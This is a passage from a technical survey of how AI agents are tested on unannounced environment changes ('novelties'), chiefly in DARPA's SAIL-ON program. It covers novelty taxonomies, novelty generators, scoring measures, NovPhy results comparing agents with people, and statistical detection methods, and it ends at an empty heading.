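- Environment: the change concerns properties that belong to no entity and that no action affects, or events and processes that depend on such properties. Example: a jolt tilts every pole once every 20 units of time.
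- Goals: a new scoring formula replaces the old one. Example: agents score for lasting longer without winning or losing.
- Events: the change concerns an event that depends partly on the environment and partly on something actions can affect. Example: a moving gravitational anomaly pulls on carts that are in motion.

SAIL-ON's description of goals covers the objectives of other agents. The test for goals is broader because it also covers changes to what counts as success for the tested agent, such as a new scoring formula.

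The types were supposed to be mutually exclusive, but some changes fit more than one. Suppose every cart now starts within two units of a block. Molineaux and colleagues list this as an object novelty, because it changes starting positions and a position belongs to a single object. It could equally be a relation, because it changes the distance between two objects. Their chess example for relations, in which rooks and bishops trade starting squares, also changes starting positions. A designer could describe the cart change in a form that passes the test for relations by recording the starting distance as a fixed property of each cart-and-block pair and referring to it in the rules.

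The formal tests also overlap as written. The minimum-distance example passes the tests for both relations and objects, because it adds a property of blocks and carts that the rules use. The push budget is listed as an example of action novelty, but it limits the pushes of every agent, including the tested agent, whose pushes the test for actions excludes.

Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that a designer's choices can move a change from one type to another. They expect the ambiguity to be worse for an agent that has learned its own description of the environment, because that description may differ from a person's yet fit all the same observations. When evaluators ask such an agent to name the type of a novelty, it may give a reasonable answer that doesn't match theirs.

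Molineaux and Dannenhauer proposed a different scheme in 2021, which compared the original environment with the changed one and ignored the steps between them. This left less room for rival descriptions, but the scheme's categories did not match the ones people find intuitive. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses simpler distinctions for a grid-based test bed. It separates changes to objects from changes to actions, and properties of one thing from relations between several. Fewer categories leave fewer boundaries to dispute, but the cart that starts near a block is still a borderline case.

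### Generating changes automatically

Experts usually design the novelties in a test by hand. Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, in *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, object that this is slow and that it biases tests towards changes people think of. They built a generator that applies 24 kinds of transformation to PDDL+ domains.

A single transformation can produce a very large number of environments, mainly because the generator can create new actions. Suppose a domain offers 20 possible conditions, and a new action needs two preconditions and two effects. There are 190 ways to choose two conditions from 20, so there are 190 × 190, or 36,100, possible actions. For three domains from the 2018 International Planning Competition, the team estimated that one transformation could produce at least 42,794, 48,573 and 1,570,323 new environments.

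Many of these would make poor tests. For example, a new type of object changes nothing if no rule refers to it. The generator is therefore meant to keep only changes that meet three conditions:

- Relevance: at least one way of acting would score differently in the new environment.
- Noticeability: at least one way of acting would lead to clearly different observations.
- Controllability: at least one way of acting would score better in the new environment than the best strategy for the old one.

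The earlier CartPole results show why controllability matters. A moderate change in gravity would fail the third condition because a near-optimal agent had almost no room to improve after the change. A moderate sideways force would pass, but a force stronger than the agent's push would fail because no strategy could keep the pole up.

Dannenhauer and colleagues tested the generator on Data Network, the largest of the three domains. They produced 136 changes, each with one transformation that affected how actions work. For each change they created ten planning problems, adding facts to the starting state so that the altered action could be used at once. For each problem, a planner made one plan from the original model and one from the changed model, and both plans ran in the changed environment. If their costs differed on any of the ten problems, the change counted as relevant. The team then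 repeated the comparison on the competition's own unadjusted problems.

All 136 changes affected those problems, for which the average cost in the original domain was 647. A few changes made the problems trivial, many made them easier, many others had little effect, and a few made them slightly harder. Because random changes to this domain created opportunities more often than obstacles, a test that counted only losses in performance as novelty would have missed many of the generated changes.

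The experimenters gave the planner the changed model, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could notice the change or learn what it was. They checked only for relevance and left controllability for later. Noticeability needed no check because the domain is fully observable. Their comparison may nevertheless provide more evidence about controllability than they claim. Wherever the plan from the changed model had a lower cost, an agent that knew about the change could do better than one that relied on the old model.

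The 136 changes are also a tiny fraction of the estimated 1.57 million, and the team expects the generator to miss many relevant ones. Random selection removes one source of bias, but people still chose the 24 kinds of transformation and the conditions for keeping a change.

### Measuring the size of a change

One simple measure of a change's size is the number of transformations in its formal description. Langley proposed that experiments vary the number of changes, but this count is a poor guide to difficulty. In CartPole, raising the sideways force from 0 to 3 and raising it from 0 to 11 are both single changes, but only the second makes the task impossible. The count also depends on the notation. The push budget takes four steps in T-SAL but might take one in a language that already had a term for budgets.

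Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, measures the change in the agent's model instead. The idea is that a novelty is hard to adapt to if the agent must rewrite much of what it knows. The theory behind it uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. The difficulty of adapting is then

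K(new solution, given the old solution) / K(new solution)

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is near 0 if a short program can turn the old solution into the new one, and near 1 if the old solution hardly helps.

No program can compute K in general, so Alspector suggests estimating it with ordinary file compression. If Z is the compressed size of a file, the distance between files x and y is

[Z(x and y together) − the smaller of Z(x) and Z(y)] / the larger of Z(x) and Z(y)

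Suppose an agent's old rules compress to 1,000 bytes, its new rules to 1,200, and the two together to 1,300. The distance is (1,300 − 1,000) / 1,200, or 0.25. The two sets of rules share most of their content, which the compressor stores only once.

Representation edit distance applies the same idea to the agent's model, such as a network of concepts or the weights of a neural network. It compares a compressed model from before the novelty with one that performs well afterwards, and divides the amount of editing by the length of the new model. Alspector leaves open exactly how to count the edits. One option he mentions is the difference in length between the two models, which would detect new concepts but could miss corrections to old ones. If a Monopoly agent adds an action for requesting loans, its model grows, but if it corrects the jail fine from $50 to $23, the model stays the same length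 and the distance is zero.

The size of a change also depends on the task. Alspector's example is the coronavirus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic. People only had to know that it caused an infectious disease to recommend quarantine and handwashing, but they needed detailed knowledge of its genome and of how its proteins fold to develop vaccines. The same virus was a larger change for the second task because people had to add far more to what they knew.

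Representation edit distance could explain why the same change is easy for one agent and hard for another. If the number of dice changes, an agent that stores it as a single value has only that value to correct, while an agent whose training has spread the two-dice odds across thousands of weights may have to adjust many of them. But the paper contains only formulas and illustrative examples, and Alspector says its predictions still need experimental testing. Calculating the distance also requires a good model of the changed world, so an agent that has just encountered a novelty cannot use it to judge how hard adapting will be.

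### Can a list of transformations describe an open world?

Boult and colleagues argue that no such list could be complete. In their view, a set of worlds, together with any enumerable set of transformations between them, forms "by definition, a closed world". A set is enumerable if a procedure could list its members one after another, even if the list never ended. Their own framework only tests for novelty, and they compare it to an equation that defines a shape by the points that satisfy it, even if no one has a method for drawing the shape.

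The argument does show that a generator can produce only what its language can express. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe their generator as capable of infinite novelties, but someone could apply T-SAL transformations forever without producing a robot that loses its GPS signal.

This limits what we can conclude from a good score on generated tests. Alspector points out that a generator contains every novelty it can test, so a developer should be able to write a program that adapts well to all of them. A developer who knew the T-SAL transformations could build an agent that responds to any surprise by searching for the sequence of transformations that best explains it. The agent might do well on every generated test but fail when it meets a change that T-SAL cannot describe.

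Dannenhauer and colleagues reply that the space is too large for a person to enumerate and must therefore contain novelty. This is a good answer to the worry that developers would prepare a separate response to each change, since they could hardly do so for 1.57 million changes. It does not address an agent that searches the same list of transformations as the generator. SAIL-ON's firewall addressed that problem by also hiding the methods for generating novelties. A generator's output can be open-ended for an agent whose designers do not know the list, even though it is closed for the people who wrote the list.

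Boult and colleagues' framework has a similar limit, because an evaluator still has to choose which quantities make up the world state. If temperature is not among them, a change in temperature cannot count as a world novelty. Boult and colleagues accept that a theory that generates novelties can be consistent with their definition, but they object to treating such a theory as complete.

### Comparing agents on the same novelty

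Molineaux and colleagues object to agent-relative definitions on practical grounds. They argue that two agents "cannot truly be compared" on the same novelty unless their prior experiences are identical. Suppose one Monopoly agent has trained with both two and three dice, and another only with two. When a third die appears, the change is a world novelty for the second agent but not for the first. If neither agent reports a change, only the first is correct. Describing the change as a move from the two-dice game to the three-dice game gives both agents the same test and lets other researchers repeat it.

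This shows that a fair comparison needs a description of the change that does not vary with the agent. But requiring identical experience is too strong. Under Boult and colleagues' CartPole measure, which ignores differences within one world, the same later worlds are novel to two agents that have practised in the normal world, even if all their games were different. The evaluator only needs to ensure that both agents have experienced the same kinds of world, which is harder if the evaluator knows little about their earlier training.

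Observation novelty and agent novelty depend on the individual agent's sensors and judgement, so an environment-based description cannot replace them. Such a description specifies what the evaluators changed, but not whether a particular agent could have seen the change or needed to respond to it. For this reason, Dannenhauer and colleagues include an agent in their formal definition of a novelty, which consists of the original environment, the modified environment and an agent for which the two produce different experiences. The definition accounts for what the agent can sense and do, but not for what it knows or how it chooses its actions.

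*NovelGym* (2024), a test bed for agents that combine planning with learning, distinguishes transformations from novelties. A transformation is a change to the environment, and it is a novelty only for agents whose knowledge, perception or representations it disrupts. For example, if evaluators flip the layout of a room, the change is a novelty for an agent that navigates by a stored map, but it may not be for one that senses the walls with LiDAR, a laser range finder. The agents' scores are comparable because both faced the same transformation, but the LiDAR agent may score higher without having adapted.

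## Testing an agent and scoring the result

A high score after a change does not prove that an agent adapted. The change may have made the task easier, or the agent may never have relied on the thing that changed. To interpret the score, evaluators need to know the performance on the task before the change, how well an agent not designed to handle novelty does after it, and whether the tested agent improves with experience. SAIL-ON's tests measured all three.

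### A trial from start to finish

Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, proposed the procedure, and Holder and colleagues describe how SAIL-ON applied it. Each trial compares the tested agent with a baseline agent, a strong agent that has no means of handling novelty. The steps are:

1. Training: both agents learn from normal instances, such as standard games of Monopoly. They see no novel ones.
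2. Normal instances: the trial opens with more normal instances. The agent gets one attempt at each, in a fixed order, and does not know how many there will be.
3. Hidden change: the evaluators introduce a novelty without announcing it, and every later instance contains it.
4. Reports: for each instance, the tested agent gives the probability that the world has changed. A probability above the agent's chosen threshold counts as a detection. The evaluators also record performance on the task, such as the percentage of games won.
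5. Recovery: both agents usually do worse at first. The baseline is unlikely to recover, while the tested agent should return to the earlier level or even exceed it.
6. Repetition: the evaluators reset the agent, so that it keeps nothing it learned, and run another trial with the change at a different point.

The reset ensures every trial tests the same agent. Without it, an agent that encountered three dice in its first trial would start the second already prepared for them.

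Pinto and colleagues tried the procedure on two Angry Birds agents, which they call A and B. They used 18 novelties and ran 50 trials for each. Each trial had 10 to 20 normal levels, followed by 100 novel ones.

A trial is easier than real use in one respect. The agents can rely on only one change occurring, so they never have to determine whether a second change has arrived or the first has ended.

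### Separating designers from evaluators

SAIL-ON's firewall was meant to stop designers from testing their agents on novelties they had invented themselves. A designer who has thought of adding a third die to Monopoly, for example, has probably also thought about how an agent should respond to it.

DARPA allowed one organization to bid for both agent and evaluation work if it explained how it would keep its agent from benefiting from its own novelty generator. For example, the organization could stop information passing between its two teams, or have its agent tested only in other organizations' domains. DARPA was also concerned about subtler bias, in which a generator happens to suit one technical approach, so it preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that picked from a long list of prepared situations.

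Agent teams still needed novelties to practise on, so DARPA encouraged them to build and share their own generators. The teams also helped to revise the list of novelty types. The firewall hid the particular changes in the test from them, but they knew the domains and the broad types of change to expect.

Testing each agent in several domains guarded against over-specialized designs. A routine that counts dice may help an agent play Monopoly but won't help it balance a pole. An agent that does well at Monopoly, pole balancing and Angry Birds is more likely to have a general method, although its designers could still have written a separate routine for each domain.

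### Scoring detection

SAIL-ON used three measures of detection:

- CDT (correctly detected trials): the fraction of trials in which the agent reports novelty after the change and never before it.
- FN-CDT: the average number of novel instances that pass before the agent reports the change. It covers only correctly detected trials, and FN stands for false negatives.
- FP (false positives): the fraction of trials in which the agent reports novelty at least once before the change.

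In trials with neither a correct detection nor a false alarm, the agent never reports a novelty. On one Angry Birds novelty, for example, agent B correctly detected the change in 74% of trials (its CDT) and raised false alarms in 2%, so it missed the change in the other 24%.

A single false alarm spoils a trial, no matter when it occurs. Pinto and colleagues argue that an agent should get no credit for reporting novelty only one instance early, because it has no information about how many normal instances remain.

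Accuracy, the fraction of instances that the agent correctly labels as normal or novel, is misleading because it depends heavily on how many normal and novel instances a trial contains. Agent A had an accuracy of 0.19 on one novelty that it never correctly detected. Agent B had a lower accuracy, 0.14, on another novelty that it correctly detected in 54% of trials with no false alarms. Agent A also reached an accuracy of 0.93 on a novelty for which it raised false alarms in 16% of trials.

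Balanced accuracy, the average of an agent's accuracy on normal instances and its accuracy on novel ones, has a different fault. It gives 0.5 both to an agent that reports novelty throughout the trial and to one that never reports it, although neither has distinguished novel instances from normal ones.

The SAIL-ON measures are also flawed, because they work only if the agent cannot guess when the change will come. If a designer learned that the Angry Birds trials never had more than 20 normal levels, an agent that always reported novelty at level 21 would have a perfect CDT and no false alarms. If the change were equally likely after any number of levels from 10 to 20, this agent would report it after an average of only five novel levels. Agent B, which tried to detect the changes, needed between 28 and 53 levels to detect several of them.

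FN-CDT can also make a poor detector look better than it is because it leaves out every trial in which detection failed. An agent that notices only the most obvious changes may appear faster than one that also finds subtle ones.

### Scoring the reaction

Two formulas measure how well an agent performs after the change:

- Novelty Reaction Performance: NRP = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it
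- Performance Task Improvement: PTI = agent's performance after / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

The evaluators calculate them over different parts of the novel sequence, which gives five measures:

| Novel instances counted | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|
| First 10% | INRP (initial) | IPTI (initial) |
| All | ONRP (overall) | OPTI (overall) |
| Last 10% | not used | APTI (asymptotic) |

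Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the tested agent wins 60% after it.

- NRP = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75
- PTI = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67

The tested agent reached three quarters of the baseline's performance before the change. It also wins twice as often as the baseline in the changed game. A PTI of 0.5 would mean that the two agents were equally good.

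The initial and asymptotic forms show whether the agent improved. If it wins 35% of the first tenth of the novel games and 75% of the last tenth, while the baseline stays at 30%, IPTI is 0.54 and APTI is 0.71.

Suppose the tested agent wins only 2% of its games after the change and the baseline wins 1%. PTI is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01), which is again 0.67. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two agents' win rates, so a useful recovery and an almost total failure can get the same score. NRP reveals the failure, because 0.02 / 0.80 is only 0.025.

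But NRP is unreliable when the novelty changes how well any agent can do. Pinto and colleagues call a novelty a bonus if the best agents can score higher than the baseline did before the change, a hazard if even the best agents must score lower, and neutral if the scores differ little. An agent that learns nothing may therefore have a high NRP after a bonus, while even a perfect agent will have a low NRP after a hazard.

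Their results include both cases. They used an earlier version of NRP, in which 0.5 means that the agent matches the baseline's old performance. After one bonus novelty, agent A scored 0.52, slightly better than the old level. But its APTI (they used the same formula under another name) was 0.49, so it did no better than the baseline in the changed game, which had become easier. After one hazard novelty, agent B's NRP was only 0.12, or about a seventh of the baseline's old performance. Its APTI was 0.74, which means that it scored nearly three times as much as the baseline over the last ten levels.

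Both formulas also depend on the baseline, and a weak baseline makes any agent look good. Angry Birds has no clear best player, so Pinto and colleagues used the average of three competition agents as their baseline.

An agent whose PTI is high from start to finish may have adapted at once, or it may have been resilient and not needed to adapt. Pinto and colleagues proposed a measure of improvement during the novel sequence, but they acknowledge that it cannot distinguish an immediate reaction from no reaction. To tell these cases apart, evaluators would have to examine the agent's internal workings or compare it with a copy whose adaptation they had switched off.

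### NovPhy: agents and people on the same tasks

*NovPhy* includes a comparison of this kind but reports plain success rates instead of ratios. Its Angry Birds levels are based on five physical scenarios: hitting a target with a single force, hitting it with several forces, and making an object roll, fall or slide onto it. The researchers combined each scenario with eight novelties, one for each SAIL-ON type, for 40 combinations in total.

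The novel levels are designed so that a player cannot avoid the novelty. For example, when gravity inverts, objects roll up ramps instead of down, and the player has to use this to reach the pig. Each novel level also needs a different solution from the normal levels before it, so the player has to adapt. This also makes the novelty easier to detect, because the player can notice that the old solution has stopped working.

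The researchers tested 11 agents:

- Three hand-written agents from an Angry Birds competition. Datalab chooses among six strategies and Eagle's Wing among five, while Pig Shooter only aims at pigs.
- Six versions of two reinforcement learners, DQN and Relational. The Offline versions stop learning after training, the Online versions continue learning during the trial, and the Adapt versions include a component called NAPPING, made for open-world learning.
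- Naive Adapt, which shoots at pigs until the novelty begins, then tries combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one works.
- A random agent, which picks where to release the bird at random.

Each agent played 40 trials of every combination. Each trial had 1 to 40 normal levels followed by 40 novel ones. The researchers told the seven learning agents (including Naive Adapt) when the novelty began, so only the hand-written and random agents had to detect it.

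The human participants were 47 volunteers aged 20 to 35, none of them experienced players. Each played ten trials of up to four normal levels and then four novel ones, and said after every level whether they had noticed a novelty.

People correctly detected the novelty in 96% of trials, usually on the first novel level. Datalab and Eagle's Wing each managed about 45%, averaged over the eight novelties, and Pig Shooter 15%. These agents looked for a change in their own success rate, which is of little use to an agent that was already failing. Pig Shooter still had the shortest average delay of any agent. Delay was measured only on successful trials, a flaw that lets an agent score well on speed even if it rarely detects the novelty. When gravity inverted, for example, Pig Shooter correctly detected the change in only 1% of trials, with an average delay of 2.5 levels, while Datalab detected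 it in 44%, with a delay of 4.75.

The next table gives the fraction of levels passed late in the novel sequence, meaning the last 20 of 40 levels for agents and the last two of four for people.

| Type | Novelty | People | DQN Adapt | Relational Adapt | DQN Offline | Datalab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Agents | A fan blows objects to the right | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
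| Actions | Air turbulence pushes objects up harder | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the right side | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Environment | Gravity inverts | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Goals | Air turbulence pushes objects down, not up | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
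| Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The most useful comparison for judging adaptation is between DQN Adapt and DQN Offline, which could not learn. With the fan, DQN Offline passed 6% of levels and DQN Adapt passed 73%. The new colour tested adaptation much less, because DQN Offline still passed 65%. After the storm, DQN Adapt did no better than DQN Offline.

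All the learning agents failed almost completely when the slingshot moved or gravity inverted. The researchers attribute this to a ready-made trajectory planner, which calculates where to release the bird to hit a given target. The planner assumes normal conditions. The adaptive agents could change their targets but could not correct the planner. The random agent, which does not aim at targets, passed 3% of the inverted-gravity levels, more than any other agent.

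The random agent's results are also a real example of the problem with PTI. When the turbulence reversed direction, the random agent passed 2% of levels and Pig Shooter passed 1%, so the random agent would have a PTI of about 0.67 with Pig Shooter as the baseline.

People clearly did better overall, but the comparison is uneven. The agents had ten times as many novel levels to learn from. The two adaptive agents scored higher than people with magnetic objects, but they had not reached the human success rate after four levels, so their higher scores do not mean that they learned as fast. People, however, may have been more alert to novelty because they were asked about it after every level. They also had a lifetime of experience with falling and rolling objects, whereas each learning agent had trained only on the normal levels of one combination.

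People had the most trouble with novelties that required precise shots. They also took longer to detect changes they could not see until they fired a bird. They had the most difficulty detecting the stronger turbulence in the single-force levels, where they only had to adjust their aim slightly. Those who missed it adapted as well as those who noticed it.

### Can evaluators predict difficulty?

A test would be easier to interpret if the evaluators knew in advance how hard each novelty was. An agent's failure on a hard novelty would then count less against it than failure on an easy one. DARPA wanted the program to produce an accepted theory of novelty, including measures that corresponded to how difficult novelties were for AI systems. The teams also labelled novelties easy, medium or hard.

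In *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023) tried to predict difficulty from the complexity of the domain. They define complexity as the range of possibilities in a domain, and difficulty as the challenge that a particular novelty poses within it. They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which covers the environment and the possible solutions to the task regardless of which agent attempts it, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's goals, planning, skills and performance.

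*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) added three groups of measures, called dimensionality, sparsity and diversity. The paper illustrates the practical problem with an underwater robot that worked well in a simulator, where any change in its sensor readings reflected a meaningful change in its surroundings. In the sea, many different readings could describe effectively the same situation. Software that treated each difference as important would keep replanning, and the robot could freeze or drift off course. Its developers solved this by grouping the readings into broader ranges. The extra complexity came from the environment and affected every task the robot might attempt.

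There is some evidence that complexity can predict performance when the system stays the same. Doctor, Task and colleagues cite work on text classification which found that features such as rare words and a large vocabulary correlated strongly with a standard classifier's results. Prediction was harder in SAIL-ON because the program compared agents with very different designs and changed their worlds during the test.

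The results in *NovPhy* may explain why Holder and colleagues found no clear set of variables that determines difficulty. Moving the slingshot to the other side was the easiest novelty for people and among the hardest for every agent. Magnetic objects were the hardest for people, but DQN Adapt passed more levels with them than with six of the other seven novelties. A single difficulty score for each novelty could not predict both the order for people and the order for agents.

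The extrinsic part of complexity is meant to account for such differences between agents. But to use it, an evaluator would have to know in advance that an agent relied on a trajectory planner with a fixed direction, and that the novelty would affect that planner. That requires studying the particular agent and novelty, whereas DARPA wanted a general measure. Holder and colleagues still think it is worth looking for features of domains and novelties that make adaptation harder for all agents.

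### Checking results from a secret test

The firewall also made the results harder to check. Reviewers normally want to know exactly what the researchers tested and, ideally, to rerun the tests. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the novelties and the methods for generating them makes this difficult, but they consider secrecy essential for building open-world agents.

In their Angry Birds results, Pinto and colleagues identify the 18 novelties only by number and never name agents A and B. A reader can see that agent A scored zero on novelty 15, but not what the change was or why the agent failed. Pinto and colleagues do not say whether they left out these details for secrecy.

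SAIL-ON's government team could check results for DARPA, but that did not let outside researchers repeat a test. Evaluators can publish their novelties after an evaluation so that others can verify the results, but designers can then prepare for those novelties, so they no longer surprise new agents.

*NovPhy* publishes its eight novelties, 350 levels for each of its templates, and a program that generates more levels. Anyone can repeat the experiment, but a designer could now write a trajectory planner that handles inverted gravity. A high score from a new agent would therefore be weaker evidence that it can handle unexpected changes than the original scores were. A test could publish some novelties for practice and comparison and keep others secret for the final evaluation.

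*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* uses "open-world" for a different kind of test, in which people closely examine how AI systems handle a few long, messy, real-world tasks. These tests don't require specifying everything in a simulator, but their small samples cannot provide the repeated trials and controlled comparisons that SAIL-ON used.

### What should count as success?

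Even a reliable score does not settle how well an agent has to perform. Under NRP, the natural target is a return to the baseline's old performance. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should go beyond robustness and be antifragile, like the immune system, meaning that it adapts quickly to harmful events and becomes better at handling them.

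By this standard, a fully developed agent not only returns to its old performance after each change but also gets faster at adjusting. If it takes 30 games to adjust to a third die, it should need fewer to adjust to a later change in the rent. SAIL-ON's trials could not measure this improvement because each trial contained only one change, and the evaluators erased everything the agent had learned afterward.

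To test for antifragility, evaluators would have to introduce several novelties in a row without a reset and measure whether recovery became faster. They would also have to vary the order, because the later novelties might simply be easier, and no reliable measure of difficulty exists to correct for that.

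## Detecting a change and identifying its kind

An agent can detect a change only by comparing what it observes with what it expects. In Monopoly, its expectations can come from the written rules. In other domains, they may come from statistics on normal runs, from labelled images, or from a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The source affects which changes the agent can detect, how often it raises false alarms, and how precisely it can describe what changed.

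### Tracking known quantities

The Monopoly agent that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built keeps a list of quantities that might change, with an expected value for each. It reads some of these quantities directly from the game state and has to infer others from the results of actions, such as selling a property.

The agent's running estimate of a loaded die's odds starts from a Dirichlet prior, which is a standard way to express an initial belief about a set of probabilities. After each roll, the agent calculates the maximum a posteriori estimate, the most probable value given both the prior and the rolls. For each face, this is

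(times rolled + prior − 1) / (total rolls + sum of priors − number of faces)

Suppose each of the six faces has a prior of 10, and 25 of the first 60 rolls are sixes. The estimated probability of a six is

(25 + 10 − 1) / (60 + 60 − 6) = 34 / 114 = 0.298

A fair die has a 0.167 probability of rolling a six, and the raw frequency of sixes is 0.417. The estimate lies between them because the prior has the same effect as 54 imaginary rolls, nine of each face. If sixes keep coming up at the same rate, the real rolls outweigh the imaginary ones, and after 600 rolls the estimate is 0.396. With a weaker prior, the estimate would change faster if the die were loaded, but also if a fair die happened to roll many sixes. After four sixes in ten rolls, a prior of 10 gives an estimate of 0.203, while a prior of 2 gives 0.313.

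In SAIL-ON's independent evaluation, each trial had 100 games. The agent correctly detected 75% to 90% of attribute novelties, such as changed rents or mortgage rates. It detected 40% to 48% of class novelties, which Kejriwal and Thomas illustrate with a new kind of building besides houses and hotels. It detected 32% to 52% of representation novelties, such as moved properties or altered colour groups. This pattern is to be expected from an agent that tracks a list of quantities, since a new kind of building may not affect any of them.

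The later agent by Thai and colleagues compares the whole predicted state of the game with the observed one. The kind of mismatch gives a first indication of what has changed:

- A player does something that is not in the model: there is a new action.
- An action fails although its preconditions hold, or succeeds although they do not: an existing action has changed.
- The state differs from the prediction although nobody has acted: a relation has changed.

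To find the exact change, the agent runs several searches like the earlier one for the jail fine, each for a different quantity.

The evaluators tested this agent on more than 60 hidden novelties in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. It raised no false alarms. It detected every change to actions and interactions and every easy or medium change to relations, but only 80% of the hard ones. Monopoly suits this method because its records are exact. If a balance is one dollar off, something in the model must be wrong, whereas a robot's position may be slightly off at every step for no important reason.

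### How false alarms add up

A detector for noisy data needs a threshold, and under SAIL-ON's scoring a single report before the change spoils the whole trial. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per instance, and the novelty comes after 100 normal instances. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095

The detector therefore spoils about 9.5% of trials. To spoil fewer than 1%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per instance. Raising the threshold can achieve this, but the agent will usually take longer to detect real changes and may miss small ones.

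The problem is worse if the agent makes a separate decision at every step. In the CartPole3D experiment by Boult and colleagues, the change came after 20 to 40 normal episodes of up to 200 steps each, or thousands of steps in total. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would spoil nearly every trial. Their detector therefore combines evidence over many steps and episodes before reporting a change.

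### Statistical tests on prediction error

The CartPole3D agent chooses its pushes by simulating their results one or two steps ahead. The same simulations provide expectations for detecting novelty. They are never quite right, even in the normal world, because the agent receives rounded positions and speeds and cannot recreate the exact state. The detector has to separate these ordinary errors from the effects of a change. It works as follows:

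1. Measure: the agent calculates 64 variables. Of these, 34 describe the objects' starting positions, nine describe speeds, and 21 are differences between the predicted and actual results of an action.
2. Learn the normal extremes: during 3,000 normal runs, the agent collects the 100 most extreme values of each variable. It fits a Weibull distribution to them, a curve that engineers and scientists also use to estimate times to failure and the height of rare floods.
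3. Score each step: the curve converts each new value into a probability that it lies outside the normal range. The agent adds the probabilities for all the variables.
4. Score each episode: the agent compares the distribution of these sums with their distribution in normal episodes.
5. Accumulate: the agent combines the evidence from successive episodes, so that a small but persistent difference can eventually trigger a report.

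In step 3, the probability for a value x above the location m is

1 − exp(−[(x − m) / s]ᶜ)

where s is the scale and c is the shape of the curve. Suppose the curve for one prediction error has a location of 3 cm, a scale of 2 cm and a shape of 2. An error of 2 cm has a probability of zero because it is below the location. An error of 5 cm gives 0.63, and one of 8 cm gives 0.998.

Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two are identical. If both are bell curves of the same width, the divergence is 0.5 when their means are one standard deviation apart and 2 when they are two standard deviations apart.

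The detector raised no false alarms in 30 trials of each combination of four novelty types and three difficulty levels. It detected every change to the balls themselves, such as their number or size, after an average of 3.8 episodes, and every change in their behaviour after an average of 8.6. It missed nearly all changes to relations and interactions (see the earlier discussion of nuisance novelty).

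The evaluators' difficulty labels did not predict how long detection took. The agent took 15.3 episodes to detect the "easy" changes in behaviour but 4.0 to detect the "hard" ones. The hard changes also lowered the agent's score more, to 0.32, compared with 0.63 for the easy ones. The detector raises its estimate after several failures in a row, so a change that makes the pole fall in episode after episode may be easier to detect than one that causes only occasional failures.

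For comparison, the team built a detector that used ordinary bell curves instead of Weibull curves. Its first version raised a false alarm in every trial. The team then made it ignore any value within three standard deviations of the mean, which reduced false alarms to 28% of trials with changed balls and 23% of trials with changed behaviour. Boult and colleagues attribute the poor result to positions and speeds that do not follow a bell curve, which is plausible, since a ball cannot move past a wall. But the bell-curve detector caught the change in all the other trials, and did so faster than the Weibull detector, with average delays of 2.7 and 4.9 episodes for the two types of change. Part of the difference in false alarms may therefore come from the bell-curve detector's more sensitive setting. Comparing the detectors at the same false-alarm rate would show how much the Weibull curves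 contributed.

The Weibull detector also roughly characterizes the change, because the agent can list which variables left their normal range. For example, 18 unusual ball speeds and no unusual cart readings suggest that the balls are moving differently. Human scorers found that the agent identified the right object and property in every trial with changed balls or changed behaviour. The agent did not try to identify how the property had changed, such as whether the balls had sped up or changed direction.

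### Rejecting unfamiliar images

An ordinary image classifier scores each known class and uses a step called softmax to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) describes the simplest way to add a rejection option, which is to reject an image if its highest probability falls below a threshold. This can fail because softmax probabilities only compare the known classes with one another. An unfamiliar animal that looks only slightly like a dog may still receive a high probability of being a dog if it looks even less like anything else the classifier knows.

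Measuring distance can avoid this problem. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) measure how far an input lies from each known class and use the smallest distance as its novelty score. Suppose a classifier used only an animal's height. Its cats average 25 cm with a standard deviation of 2, and its dogs average 50 cm with a standard deviation of 10. An animal 35 cm tall is 5 standard deviations from the average cat but only 1.5 from the average dog, so its score is 1.5. An animal 100 cm tall is 5 standard deviations from the average dog and even further from the average cat, so its score is 5. With a threshold of 3, the classifier would reject only the taller animal. Real classifiers use many features learned by a network, but the calculation follows the same pattern.

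The Extreme Value Machine, which the 2020 review also describes, sets its boundaries with Weibull curves. For each training image, it halves the distances to the nearest images from other classes and fits a curve to the results. The further a new image lies from a training image, the less likely it is to belong to the same class. The boundary is therefore tight where two classes are close and looser where a class has no near neighbours.

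These methods test whether an object is unfamiliar, so they miss familiar objects in unexpected places. Liu and colleagues give the example of a deer in a crowded city street. A classifier trained to recognize deer will label it correctly and report nothing unusual. To detect this contextual novelty, an agent must also estimate how likely a deer is to appear in such a street.

### Surprise in a learned world model

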